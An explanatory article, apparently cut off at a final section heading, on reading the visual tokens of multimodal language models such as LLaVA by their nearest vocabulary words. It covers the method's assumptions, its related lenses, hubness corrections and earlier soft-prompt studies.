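# Reading images and sounds inside a language model by their nearest vocabulary words

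## How an image enters a language model, and how its nearest words are found

Nearest-word lookup is a method for inspecting language models that accept images or speech as well as text. Such a model receives a picture or recording as a series of vectors (lists of numbers) in the same format it uses for words. The lookup takes one of these vectors and lists the vocabulary words whose own vectors point in the most similar direction. If the vector for one patch of a photograph lies closest to those for "dog" and "puppy", the patch may enter the language model as something dog-like. The method needs no training or labelled data, but people who have tried it disagree about how far to trust the words it returns.

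The lookup relies on how text enters a language model. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with a vector, which is one row of a large table called the embedding matrix. In Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and each row holds 4,096 numbers. Everything after that is arithmetic on vectors. The arithmetic works on any vector of the same length, so engineers can also feed in vectors that didn't come from the table.

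### From a photograph to 576 vectors

Researchers have most often studied LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) in this way. Liu, Li and colleagues introduced the model in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) and built it from three parts. An encoder turns the image into feature vectors, a small network called the projector converts those into vectors in the language model's format, and the language model uses them to generate text. Most studies use LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues presented later that year in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). It has a higher-resolution encoder and a slightly larger projector.

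Suppose someone gives LLaVA-1.5 a photograph, 1,200 pixels wide and 800 high, of a dog with a red collar lying on a lawn. The encoder takes only squares of 336 by 336 pixels, so the software must first make the picture square. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes padding it, while *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes cropping it. The choice matters to anyone who plans to read the patches. Padding leaves the photograph 336 pixels wide and 224 high, with bands of filler above and below, so a third of the vectors represent filler. Cropping removes 200 of the original pixels from both the left and right sides, and the model never receives whatever was there.

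The encoder divides the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, giving a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 patches. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) gives the same grid for this model. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is initially 588 numbers. The encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to give an image and its matching caption similar vectors. The variant in LLaVA-1.5 has 24 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). In each layer, information can pass from any patch to any other. By the end, the feature vector at the position of the dog's ear also carries information about the lawn, the collar and perhaps that this is an outdoor snapshot. A word that fits the picture but not the patch therefore does not prove that the reading is faulty.

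CLIP's training compared one summary vector for the whole image with one for the whole caption. LLaVA uses the vectors at the individual patch positions, which CLIP's training never matched individually with words.

The projector in LLaVA-1.5 consists of two layers with a nonlinear function (GELU) between them. It processes each patch separately, using the same weights, and turns the patch's feature vector of 1,024 numbers into a vector of 4,096 numbers, called a visual token. In the first LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix W, so a visual token was W times the feature vector.

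The 576 visual tokens then go into the input sequence along with the text. If the question "What is on the lawn?" is seven tokens long, the language model receives 583 vectors, and only the seven from the text are rows of the embedding matrix. The model's 32 layers process all the vectors in the same way. Neo and colleagues classify the visual tokens as soft prompts, meaning learned input vectors that don't correspond to words.

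An untrained projector produces noise. Liu's team trains it in two stages. In the first they freeze the encoder and the language model, so that their weights stay as they are, and adjust only the projector on pairs of images and captions. The aim is to raise the probability of the right caption:

log p(caption | image, instruction) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | image, instruction, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the caption's tokens. The second stage trains the projector and the language model together on questions and answers about images, with the encoder still frozen. LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 examples in the first stage and 665,000 in the second.

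Liu and colleagues compare the first stage to training "a compatible visual tokenizer for the frozen LLM". The comparison is only partly accurate, because every token from a real tokenizer corresponds to a row of the embedding matrix, while the projector can output any vector. The formula above rewards the projector only for making the caption more probable, and has no term for how close its vectors are to a row.

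LLaVA-1.5 is an old model by now, but the design has lasted. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, attached a projector of 50 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion, and trained nothing but the projector. What has changed in newer systems is mostly the bookkeeping between patches and tokens:

- Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. One token covers sixteen patches, and one list of words has to serve for all of them.
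- InternVL3.5 merges each block of two by two patches into one token.
- Qwen3-VL, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), also merges two by two, and the number of tokens varies with the size of the image. It has a further route for visual information as well: features from three levels of the encoder pass through projectors of their own and join the vectors inside the first three layers of the language model. A lookup at the input misses that material entirely.

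Speech models follow the same plan, with an audio encoder in place of CLIP and stretches of sound in place of patches.

### The lookup, step by step

A vector has a length and a direction. The length, written ‖v‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

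Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, call their version of the lookup EmbedLens and define it in one line. With h for the vector under inspection and eᵢ for the embedding-matrix row of token i, it is

Lookup(h) = the k tokens i with the highest (h · eᵢ) / (‖h‖ ‖eᵢ‖)

As a procedure:

1. Run the image through the encoder and the projector, and pick one visual token h.
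2. Compute the cosine similarity between h and every row of the embedding matrix.
3. Sort the rows by that number and keep the top k, often five.
4. Print the tokens to which those rows belong.

Comparing all 576 patches of an image in LLaVA-1.5 with all 32,000 vocabulary rows requires about 18 million cosines, which a graphics processor computes quickly. The rows should come from the finished model rather than the original Vicuna, because the second training stage can change them.

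In a toy example, the vocabulary has three words, each with a three-entry vector of length 1. The projector turns a patch of the dog photograph into the vector (6, 3, 2), which has length √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7.

| Word | Its vector | Dot product with (6, 3, 2) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 0) | 6 | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 |
| grass | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |
| red | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |

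The reading is "dog, grass, red". For a patch that shows fur, a red collar and a bit of lawn, that looks very good.

If we add a fourth entry that none of the three words uses, making the patch (6, 3, 2, 24), its length is 25 and the cosines shrink to 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. The reading is still "dog, grass, red". The lookup always returns k words, whether or not the best of them is a close match, so a list without its cosines is hard to judge.

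Cosine similarity also ignores length. A patch vector of (60, 30, 20) has the same cosines as the (6, 3, 2) in the table, although it is ten times as long. The language model treats the two differently because each of its layers adds an update to the vector. Adding (0, 3, 0) to (6, 3, 2) gives (6, 6, 2), which is as close to "grass" as to "dog". Adding the same update to (60, 30, 20) barely changes the cosines. The effect may be large in real models. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the vectors that enter LLaVA-1.5 and found that the visual ones are typically ten to a hundred times as long as the textual ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that this extra length keeps visual tokens almost unchanged through the first layers.

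The word lists also do not show position. Vicuna marks the order of its inputs inside the attention steps, where it rotates vectors by an angle that depends on their place in the sequence, and the projector's output comes before those steps. Patch 1 and patch 576 would therefore get the same words if their vectors were the same, and "dog" in one list and "grass" in another do not show whether the dog is on the grass or beside it. CLIP adds its own position information, so a patch's vector may retain some trace of its place, but the word list does not display it. For many questions the loss may be small. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the visual tokens at random, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell by less than three percentage points on each of four benchmarks, though they add that such benchmarks may not test spatial reasoning very hard.

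Finally, the lookup leaves out context. It handles one visual token at a time, whereas the language model combines each token with its neighbours and with the question. If the nearest word is "red", the lookup doesn't show whether it describes a collar, a ball or a sunset. The vocabulary words lack context too, because the embedding matrix has a single row for "bat", whether the animal or the club. The matrix also captures rather little meaning. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) looked up the neighbours of ordinary word vectors, such as those for "car" and "ocean", and found mostly variants of the same word rather than synonyms, so a list of five words may hold only one or two ideas.

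### The logit lens and the contextual lookup

Studies often run the nearest-word lookup alongside two other methods that also put words to a vector. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes all three with one scheme. Each method has a set of candidate descriptions, a reference vector for each candidate, and a similarity function that scores the inspected vector against each reference. It returns the k highest-scoring candidates. For the nearest-word lookup, which the paper calls EmbeddingLens, the candidates are the vocabulary, the references are the rows of the embedding matrix, and the similarity function is the cosine.

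The logit lens also uses the model's vocabulary, but takes its reference vectors from the output end of the model. After its last layer, a language model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix, which gives every vocabulary token a score, or logit, for how likely it is to come next. The logit lens applies this matrix to a vector from an earlier layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Its similarity function is the dot product, so both the length and the direction of a reference vector affect the score. Researchers first used it on text-only models in 2020. It tends to work best in the late layers, whose vectors are close to what the output matrix normally receives. Because the output matrix is built to predict the next token, the lens can return a continuation instead of a description. In an image of printed text, Krojer and colleagues show a spot where their own method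 returned "couch" and the logit lens returned the continuations "es" and "potato".

The contextual lookup, which Krojer and colleagues introduced as LatentLens, also changes the candidates that a visual token is compared with. Before looking at any image, they ran about three million picture captions through the language model and stored the words' vectors from eight layers. The lookup then compares a visual token with these stored vectors, again by cosine, and returns a word in its caption, such as "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" for a patch of a church tower. An animal bat and a baseball bat have different vectors here because each vector also reflects the surrounding caption. Preparing the store takes about 13 hours and 26 gigabytes for each language model, and the results depend on which captions it contains. The best match may come from a different layer than the visual token,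 and the method works on the projector's output as well as deeper in the model.

### Who supplied the word?

A researcher can take the vector for any of these methods from the input or from a later layer, and the choice decides what a word can prove. Inside the language model, each layer changes the vector at a given position by adding two things to it:

new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

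The attention update adds information from earlier positions, including other patches and any text before the image. The feed-forward update comes from weights learned mostly during training on text, where dogs and lawns are often mentioned together. By layer 20, the vector for the dog patch is the projector's output plus forty such updates. If "dog" is first in the list at that layer, the encoder and projector may have supplied it, or the language model may have inferred it from the grass and the collar. Fan and colleagues raise this objection to readings through the output matrix, and it applies to any method that starts from a later layer.

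At the projector's output, the language model has not yet added anything to the vector, so anything word-like in it comes from the encoder and the projector. Only a lookup at this point can separate their contribution from what the language model adds later. This separation applies only to the processing of a given image, because the projector learned its mapping from the language model's errors, and LLaVA's second stage trained the projector and language model together.

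Lee and colleagues got different answers from two lenses when they used a picture of a dog on grass to test whether the frozen GLM-5.2 builds the concept of a dog from raw visual features or receives it already formed. Under the logit lens, "dog" became the nearest word to the dog's patches only in the middle layers, which suggested that the language model builds the concept. They then read the same picture in the same model with a Jacobian lens, which corrects each word's reference vector for the approximate effect of the remaining layers on the signal. "Dog" was now the nearest word from layer 12 of 78, which suggested that the encoder and projector supply the concept.

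The nearest-word lookup at the input cannot settle such a dispute in this model, because the visual tokens lay no closer to any word than random vectors did. The lack of a close word does not show that the concept was missing, because the projector may well have encoded it in a direction that belongs to no single word. When the lookup does find a close and fitting word at the input, that is evidence that the information was already there.

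Most people who use the lookup want to know whether a near word shows how the model interprets the input. A fitting word is not enough to show this. The word has to agree with what people see in the image or hear in the recording more often than chance, and the model's answers have to depend on whatever the word identifies. For example, a patch could lie very close to "dog" while the model, asked what is on the lawn, answers "a fox".

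Researchers disagree about whether LLaVA meets the first requirement. Neo and colleagues, relying on earlier work, hold that the projector's output has no meaning when read through the vocabulary, but Fan and colleagues report that they can recover many of the objects in an image by reading the output this way.

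## Why a projected input may lie near the right word, or far from it

The design of a projector does not determine how close its output comes to the vocabulary, so either side could be right about a given model. People who use the lookup assume that training brings a visual token close to a fitting word, that one word can describe one patch, that a vector's direction matters and its length does not, that the embedding matrix is the right place to look for neighbours, and that no word lies close to everything. Each assumption can fail independently, and measurements support some much better than others.

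### What caption training rewards

In the first stage of training, LLaVA's projector learns only from the caption loss, L_caption, which is the negative log-probability of the right caption, summed over its tokens. Writing out the probability of a single token shows which vectors serve as targets. The language model condenses everything before position t into a final vector zₜ and compares it with the rows of the output matrix. With u_w for the row of token w, the probability that the next word is "dog" is

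p(dog | …) = exp(u_dog · zₜ) / Σ_w exp(u_w · zₜ)

so if the caption does continue with "dog", the loss falls when zₜ moves towards u_dog. But zₜ belongs to a text position and comes out of the last layer. The visual token for the dog's fur went in 32 layers earlier, and training shifts it in whatever direction makes u_dog · zₜ larger at the far end. Nearest-word lookup uses a different row, e_dog from the embedding matrix. That row enters the loss only as an input, once the caption contains "dog" and the model has to predict the word after it. The loss never compares e_dog with a patch. (Some language models use one matrix for both purposes, which makes u_dog and e_dog the same row. Even then the row is a target for zₜ and not for the visual token.)

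Captions are also short. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Analyzing Fine-Grained Alignment and Enhancing Vision Understanding in Multimodal Language Models* that captions describe a few prominent things and leave out most of the picture. A patch of floor, for example, may never have a matching word in the caption. In LLaVA-1.5, the team found that many such patches lay closest to meaningless or garbled tokens.

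The same team tried out what happens when the loss does contain the rows. They labelled the objects in LLaVA's training images automatically. For each object p they averaged the visual tokens that cover it, which gives v⁽ᵖ⁾, and the embedding-matrix rows of its label, which gives t⁽ᵖ⁾. A second loss over the P objects in an image then penalised any angle between the two:

L_patch = 1 − (1/P) Σₚ cos(v⁽ᵖ⁾, t⁽ᵖ⁾)

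One study trained a projector with the loss L_caption + β L_patch, with β rising from 0 to 5, and measured the cosine similarity between objects and their labels on 100 photographs.

| Projector | Mean cosine between an object's visual tokens and its label |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.06 |
| Caption loss only | 0.07 |
| Caption loss and patch loss | 0.56 |

By this measure, caption training left the visual tokens hardly any closer to their labels than random weights did. It did make the labels somewhat better at picking out the right region of the image, so the ranking of the cosines can improve while their size barely changes. The model with the ordinary projector still describes images quite well, so a projector can work without placing the visual tokens for a dog near the word "dog".

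There is also reason to expect a projected input to lie near the right word. Before the projector was attached, the language model had only received rows of the embedding matrix as input, so it learned to compute what it knows about dogs starting from e_dog, the row for "dog". If the model stays frozen, producing a vector close to that row may be the easiest way for the projector to get "dog" into the caption, while a vector unlike any word's might trigger nothing useful. Krojer and colleagues give this kind of compatibility as their motive for trying the lookup.

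The argument makes closeness to the right word likely but doesn't guarantee it, as soft prompts show. Soft prompts also steer a frozen model, and training can put them anywhere. Krojer's team recounts that earlier researchers who looked up the words nearest to soft prompts sometimes found interpretable ones, but these were generic and only broadly related to the task. The argument is also weaker in LLaVA's second stage, when the language model's weights can adapt to the projector as well as the projector to the language model.

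When Krojer's team first read visual tokens with the plain lookup, in a model that joins CLIP to the language model OLMo-7B, the nearest words had cosines of roughly 0.07 to 0.15. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016, positive or negative, and the highest of 50,000 such cosines is nearly 0.07. The weakest matches were therefore about as close as a random vector's best match would be if the vocabulary filled its space evenly. Real vocabularies do not, so the comparison is rough. Still, more of the words fitted the picture than the team expected, so a low cosine is a reason to check a word but does not show that the word is wrong.

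### Several meanings in one vector

One reason for low cosines may be that a patch seldom holds only one thing, as with the fur, collar and lawn in the dog patch. Jiang and colleagues propose that a visual token v is a sparse sum of word vectors,

v ≈ Σₖ αₖ wₖ

in which k runs over a small set of tokens that together name everything in the patch, wₖ is the embedding-matrix row of token k, and αₖ is its weight.

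Fan and colleagues found some evidence that one patch can carry several attributes. They drew single objects and characters small enough to fit inside one patch, and asked LLaVA-1.5 what the object was, what colour it was and how many there were. The model recognised only six objects, but for five of those it also got the colour and number right. When a character and its background differed in colour, though, the model tended to give the background's colour, so some of the colour information in its answers may come from outside the object.

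If a visual token is a sum, plain lookup is a poor way to take it apart, since it tends to return several near-synonyms of the largest component. Jiang's team uses matching pursuit instead, an older algorithm from signal processing that removes each word from the vector before it looks for the next. Suppose the vocabulary consists of dog (1, 0, 0), puppy (0.96, 0.28, 0), grass (0, 1, 0) and red (0, 0, 1), all of length 1, and the patch is (5, 0, 3). Plain lookup with k = 2 returns "dog" and "puppy". Matching pursuit goes like this:

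1. Take the dot product of the patch with every word: dog 5, puppy 4.8, red 3, grass 0. Select "dog".
2. Subtract 5 times the vector for "dog" from the patch, which leaves (0, 0, 3).
3. Take the dot products again, now with the remainder: red 3, and 0 for the other three. Select "red".
4. Subtract 3 times "red". Nothing remains, and the patch turns out to be 5 × dog + 3 × red.

"Puppy" dropped out in step 3 because "dog" already contained almost everything "puppy" shares with the patch. The subtraction works this way only for word vectors of length 1. Real word vectors vary in length, so a user has to rescale them first.

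The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it never revises an earlier choice, so it can choose the wrong words. If we add a little grass to the patch, it becomes (5, 1, 3), or 5 × dog + 1 × grass + 3 × red. "Puppy" now has the highest dot product, 5.08 against 5 for "dog". Subtracting it leaves (0.12, −0.42, 3). The algorithm then chooses "red", followed by "dog" with a dot product of only 0.12. It never chooses "grass", because subtracting "puppy" removed more of the second dimension than the patch contained.

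Jiang and colleagues support their hypothesis only with examples, since nobody has a list of all the right words for a patch. In LLaVA-1.5, they recovered words such as "TV" and "white" for some patches, but many others remained uninterpretable. A good fit to the formula would not prove much unless the sum uses few words, because a vocabulary of 32,000 embeddings in 4,096 dimensions can almost certainly reproduce any vector given enough words.

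The measured cosines are also too low for a short sum. A vector made of n perpendicular words in equal parts has a cosine of 1/√n with each of them. For four words that is 0.5, while a cosine of 0.1 takes a hundred words, too many for the sum to be sparse. If the nearest word has a cosine of 0.1, it accounts for 1% of the vector's squared length, and five such words account for about 5%. Taken literally, the hypothesis therefore seems false for projectors that learned only from captions. A weaker version can still be true, where the vector is a few fitting words plus a large remainder that has no names in the vocabulary.

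### Length and direction

Visual tokens are also very long in models other than LLaVA-1.5, though the lookup ignores length. Krojer's team trained projectors for nine combinations of three encoders and three language models, and in all nine the visual tokens were longer than the text tokens, often by one or two orders of magnitude. Their length depends heavily on the language model. The longest visual tokens measured about 1,000 with OLMo-7B, while some exceeded 100,000 with LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

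Such lengths would make the cosine misleading if they came from only a few dimensions. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999, although only their first entries match. To check for this, Krojer and colleagues plotted the individual entries of the longest visual token from each of their nine models. The entries formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution with no extreme outliers, so the excess length was spread over all of the 3,584 to 4,096 dimensions. Their standard deviation was about 10 to 20 with OLMo and 1,700 to 11,000 with the other two language models.

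This is reassuring, but the sample is small, with only one token per model, and all of them are extreme cases. Only the LLaMA3 tokens came from the input. With OLMo and Qwen2, the longest vectors occurred at layer 24, where the language model had already added a good deal to them. The team also checked separately for single dimensions that dominate the cosine and found no systematic sign of them.

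The architecture is another reason to think that direction matters more than length. Models of the Llama family, which includes Vicuna, rescale each vector to a standard size before every attention and feed-forward step. A visual token's vector and a copy ten times as long therefore produce the same updates in the first layer, but adding those updates turns the longer vector less.

Fan and colleagues tested whether that difference in length matters by multiplying every projected visual token by 0.01 before it entered LLaVA-1.5. Qi's figures put visual tokens at ten to a hundred times the length of text vectors, so the scaled tokens would be between a tenth of the length of text vectors and equal to it. The early layers then actively transformed the visual tokens, much as they do text, and the model's visual understanding got worse, though Fan's team does not quantify the decline. Scaling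 left every cosine unchanged, so each patch kept the same nearest words. Two inputs can therefore have identical word lists and lead to different answers. Direction may well hold most of the content, but length affects whether that content survives the first layers.

### The middle-layer match

Nearest-word lookup compares visual tokens with word vectors at the point where both enter the model, but Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens more closely resemble words from further inside the model. They stored representations of caption words from layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and the last two, then checked which of these layers supplied the five nearest neighbours of visual tokens at the input. When OLMo-7B was combined with the encoder SigLIP, most neighbours came from layer 8. With Qwen2-7B and SigLIP, most came from layer 16, regardless of which layer the visual token was taken from.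 Six off-the-shelf models, including LLaVA-1.5, showed a similar match with later layers, although in Qwen2-VL it was only with layer 4.

The eight layers compared did not include the embedding matrix itself. Layers 1 and 2 did worse than the middle layers, and it would be surprising if the embedding rows they start from did better. The plain lookup's cosines were much lower than those the contextual lookup later gave.

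A likely explanation is that CLIP has already added context to the visual tokens, as the language model's first layers do for text, which enters as rows of the embedding matrix without context. This also changes the conclusion of the argument about frozen models, because layer 9 normally receives the output of layer 8, not rows of the embedding matrix. A projector could work with a frozen model by producing vectors like layer 8's output, provided the earlier layers leave them intact.

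Visual tokens mostly stay close to their input vectors through the early layers, while text tokens move away sooner. Krojer's team compared each vector with its own starting point. Text tokens fell below a cosine of 0.4 with their input vectors by about layer 4, whereas visual tokens often stayed above 0.8 until the middle of the model. *Process then Retrieve* reports the same contrast in the 18-layer PaliGemma-3B, where visual tokens hardly changed from one layer to the next in layers 1 to 10, and text tokens changed abruptly at layer 7. Replacing the visual vectors in layers 15–17 with those from layers 2–4 shifted the model's output distribution by only 0.20, measured as KL divergence (which is 0 when two distributions are the same). Doing this with the text vectors shifted it by 34.23. The shift for images may also be small because attention to visual tokens is low in most of this model's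 layers, so any change to them may have little effect on the output.

The stability is consistent with the idea that visual tokens need no early processing, but how much it proves is debatable. The tokens' vectors are so long that the layers' updates barely turn them, so the figures would look much the same even if the tokens did need early processing. Qwen2-VL is again an exception. The figure for its visual tokens drops from 0.96 to 0.10 through the model, and its makers trained the language model with the other parts instead of freezing it.

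An experiment by Fan and colleagues supports the first reading. They let the visual tokens skip the early layers of LLaVA-1.5 and enter at a later one, and retrained the model for each entry point.

| Visual tokens enter at | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| The input, as usual | 52.7 |
| Layer 4 | 53.2 |
| Layer 5 | 53.3 |
| Layer 6 | 52.9 |
| Layer 8 | 51.9 |
| Layer 10 | 51.3 |

Skipping four to six layers did not hurt performance on average and may have improved it slightly. But each version could adapt to its new entry point, so we can't infer from this result where the original projector's vectors belonged.

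A miss in the lookup is therefore weak evidence. A visual token with no fitting word nearby in the embedding matrix may still resemble that word's representation at layer 8, which the plain lookup does not check.

### Words that are close to everything

Some vectors, called hubs, turn up as neighbours whatever one looks up. Suppose the vocabulary consists of "dog" at (1, 0), "car" at (0, 1) and a meaningless word fragment at (0.7, 0.7). An image patch showing a dog lies at (6, 5), and one showing a car lies at (5, 6). The fragment is the nearest neighbour of both patches.

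| | dog | car | fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog patch, cosine as it stands | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.996 |
| Car patch, cosine as it stands | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.996 |
| Dog patch, after subtracting the means | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Car patch, after subtracting the means | −0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

At first, the fragment is the nearest word to both patches. The patches differ in the right way, but the difference is small compared with a component they share, about 5.5 in each dimension, and the fragment happens to point along that component. Subtracting the patch average, (5.5, 5.5), from each patch and the word average, (0.57, 0.57), from each word fixes this. The dog patch becomes (0.5, −0.5) and "dog" becomes (0.43, −0.57), which is nearly the same direction. The fragment becomes (0.13, 0.13), at right angles to both patches.

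Hubs are typical of spaces with many dimensions. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates the cause with random points. Distances between the points vary widely in three dimensions, but in 300 dimensions most are near 25 and none of the 10,000 measured is below 20. When all points are about equally far away, a small difference in distance decides which is nearest. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) explains that this favours the points closest to the average of the data, which become neighbours of many others without resembling them.

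Nielsen and colleagues counted how often each vector appears among the ten nearest neighbours of others, and called it a hub if it appeared at least 100 times. When they compared vocabulary tokens with one another in the output matrices of five language models, the main hubs were mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces in Pythia and line endings from program code in Llama. They expect the embedding matrix to behave similarly, and they advise anyone making such comparisons to correct for hubs. *Process then Retrieve* contains a hint that they are right about the embedding matrix. In PaliGemma, the neighbours of ordinary words included a few spelling variants first, then fragments such as "pz" and the name of a homework website, Numerade.

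Nielsen's team found that, with distances that rank neighbours as the cosine does, OLMo was the only one of the five models without a high degree of hubness. OLMo is also the language model in which Krojer's team got the most readable words from the plain lookup. This may be a coincidence, since Nielsen's team measured the output matrix, but it deserves a follow-up because hubs would be a simple explanation for why the lookup works well in one model and badly in another.

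Using cosines instead of straight-line distances removes one kind of hub. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, found that embedding matrices contain a cluster of very short rows near the origin, which are the nearest neighbours of most other tokens by straight-line distance. Scaling all rows to length 1 removed their influence in most of the eleven models tested. It did not in GLM-4.7, because 485 nearly empty rows point the same way and stay crowded together after scaling. Hubs near the average direction also remain. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) derives conditions under which one central vector is the nearest neighbour by cosine of almost every point in a collection. The effect is weaker when the data fall into separate clusters.

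A user can check for hubs by counting how often each token appears in the lists of nearest words. A thousand images in LLaVA-1.5 give 576,000 patches, and listing five words for each patch gives 2.88 million entries. If these were spread evenly over the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, each token would appear 90 times, so a fragment that appears 50,000 times is suspect. But a frequent token isn't necessarily a hub. "White" may be frequent because many things in photographs are white. A word can also recur because the visual tokens themselves repeat. Fan and colleagues found that a sizeable share of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens are nearly identical from one image to the next. Krojer's team noticed that visual tokens without a fitting word often shared the same nearest words and often came from dull parts of the background. Either hubs or repeated visual tokens could produce this pattern.

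Corrections for hubs are older than today's language models. Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014), in *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem*, mapped image vectors into a space of word vectors and labelled each with its nearest word, which is nearest-word lookup in all but name. Hubs pushed the correct labels down the list. Taking into account how close each word lay to many other mapped vectors brought consistent improvements in labelling images. A later formula, which *MINER* (2026) applies to image search, works on the same principle. Adapted to patches and words, it is

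corrected score = 2 × cos(patch, word) − r(patch) − r(word)

where r is the average similarity to the k nearest items on the other side. A word that is close to every patch has a high r and loses points for it. Such corrections are not interchangeable, however. In the example with the fragment this one fails: leaving out r(patch), which is the same for all words, the dog patch scores 0.996 for the fragment and only 0.83 for "dog".

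In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues added an update on hubs to their paper. The contextual lookup had done worst in Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, where the share of readable tokens dropped sharply in some layers. The team traced the drops to a few stored word vectors that had become the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. They corrected this by standardising each dimension j:

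x′ⱼ = (xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

The mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ come from separate data and are computed separately for visual tokens and words. Subtracting the mean has the same effect as in the dog and car example, and dividing by the standard deviation keeps dimensions with a wide spread from dominating the cosine. With these changes and the same images and judge, readability stayed at roughly 50 to 80% in all layers of the three models. The apparent loss of meaning in those layers was therefore largely due to the measurement.

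The correction may also change the middle-layer match. If a handful of vectors from one layer are the neighbours of most visual tokens, that layer will seem to match best regardless of the tokens' content. The update corrects the readability scores but not the comparison of layers.

Nobody seems to have tried standardising on the plain nearest-word lookup. The result for the contextual lookup may not carry over, because the hubs there were vectors of words in captions and the embedding matrix has hubs of its own. The test would take little compute, since it needs only the mean and standard deviation of the embedding matrix's rows, the same two figures for visual tokens from a set of images, and a second round of scoring. The images need to be varied, because subtracting an average taken only over pictures of dogs would remove what the tokens encode about dogs. Until someone runs the test,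 low readability under the plain lookup could mean that the visual tokens are unlike words, or that a few junk tokens rank above the words that fit.

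## What researchers saw when they read single examples

Researchers read trained vectors by their nearest words in text-only models before they did so in LLaVA. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) froze T5, a language model from Google, and trained a soft prompt for each task, made of up to 100 input vectors placed in front of the text. They then listed the five vocabulary tokens nearest to each vector.

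The five words closest to each vector usually had related meanings. One vector was closest to "Technology", "technology", "Technologies", "technological" and "technologies", and another to "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors from the same space didn't produce such clusters, and the team took this as a sign that soft prompts learn "word-like" representations.

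A tight cluster is weaker evidence than it looks. Since variants of one word tend to be neighbours in the embedding matrix, five of them amount to a single observation. The vector may also have started near them. In some runs the team gave the soft prompt the embedding-matrix rows of the task's possible answers as its starting values, and those answers were often still among the nearest words after training. The runs that began with random numbers are better evidence. The answers turned up there too, though as neighbours of several vectors at once. (Projectors normally start from random weights, so this problem doesn't arise with visual tokens.)

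The words nearest to a prompt's vectors made little sense when read in order, and several vectors in a long prompt often had the same neighbours. In one case, though, the neighbours seemed to fit the task. Prompts for BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions, often lay near "science", "technology" and "engineering", and about 20% of BoolQ's questions concern nature or science. Lester and colleagues suggest that the prompt may prepare the model for scientific subjects, but add that this needs more investigation. It would help to know how often the same three words appear near prompts for tasks unrelated to science.

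Later work on soft prompts was no more encouraging. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) judged trained prompts by their faithfulness (roughly, whether the words match what the prompt does) and scrutability (roughly, whether a person can follow the words). Existing methods did not naturally meet this standard. When the team trained GPT-2 prompts to be more interpretable, the prompts performed worse on the task.

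### Ten words for a photograph

ClipCap, a 2021 captioning system, is an early example of applying the lookup to images. CLIP summarises the photograph in one vector, a mapping network turns that vector into ten prefix vectors, and GPT-2 continues from them with a caption. ClipCap's developers read each prefix vector as its closest GPT-2 token, so each photograph gets ten tokens, none tied to a particular part of the picture.

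The developers looked up the vocabulary words nearest to the prefix vectors in two versions of the system. In one, they had trained GPT-2 together with the mapping network, and the words named things in the picture, such as "motorcycle" and "showcase" for one photograph. In the other, they had kept GPT-2 frozen, and the words were essentially unreadable. Different images also shared a considerable part of their prefix vectors. The developers attribute this to the mapping network having to steer a frozen GPT-2 towards writing captions as well as describe the image, since the steering is the same for every image. If so, the shared part of the prefix acts as a soft prompt.

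ClipCap's two versions differed in their mapping networks as well as in whether GPT-2 was trained. The version with the trained GPT-2 used a small feed-forward network. The version with the frozen GPT-2 used a transformer, which takes in ten learned vectors that are the same for every image, and that alone might make its outputs more alike. ClipCap therefore doesn't establish why frozen and trained models might differ, which would require retraining one model under both conditions. It does show that a prefix can be unreadable and still work, since the frozen version wrote better captions on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

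Krojer and colleagues cite ClipCap as one source of the view that the lookup rarely reveals meaning in visual tokens at the input. They also note that ClipCap's developers, like Jiang's team later, showed only examples from one or two models.

### Twenty patches drawn at random

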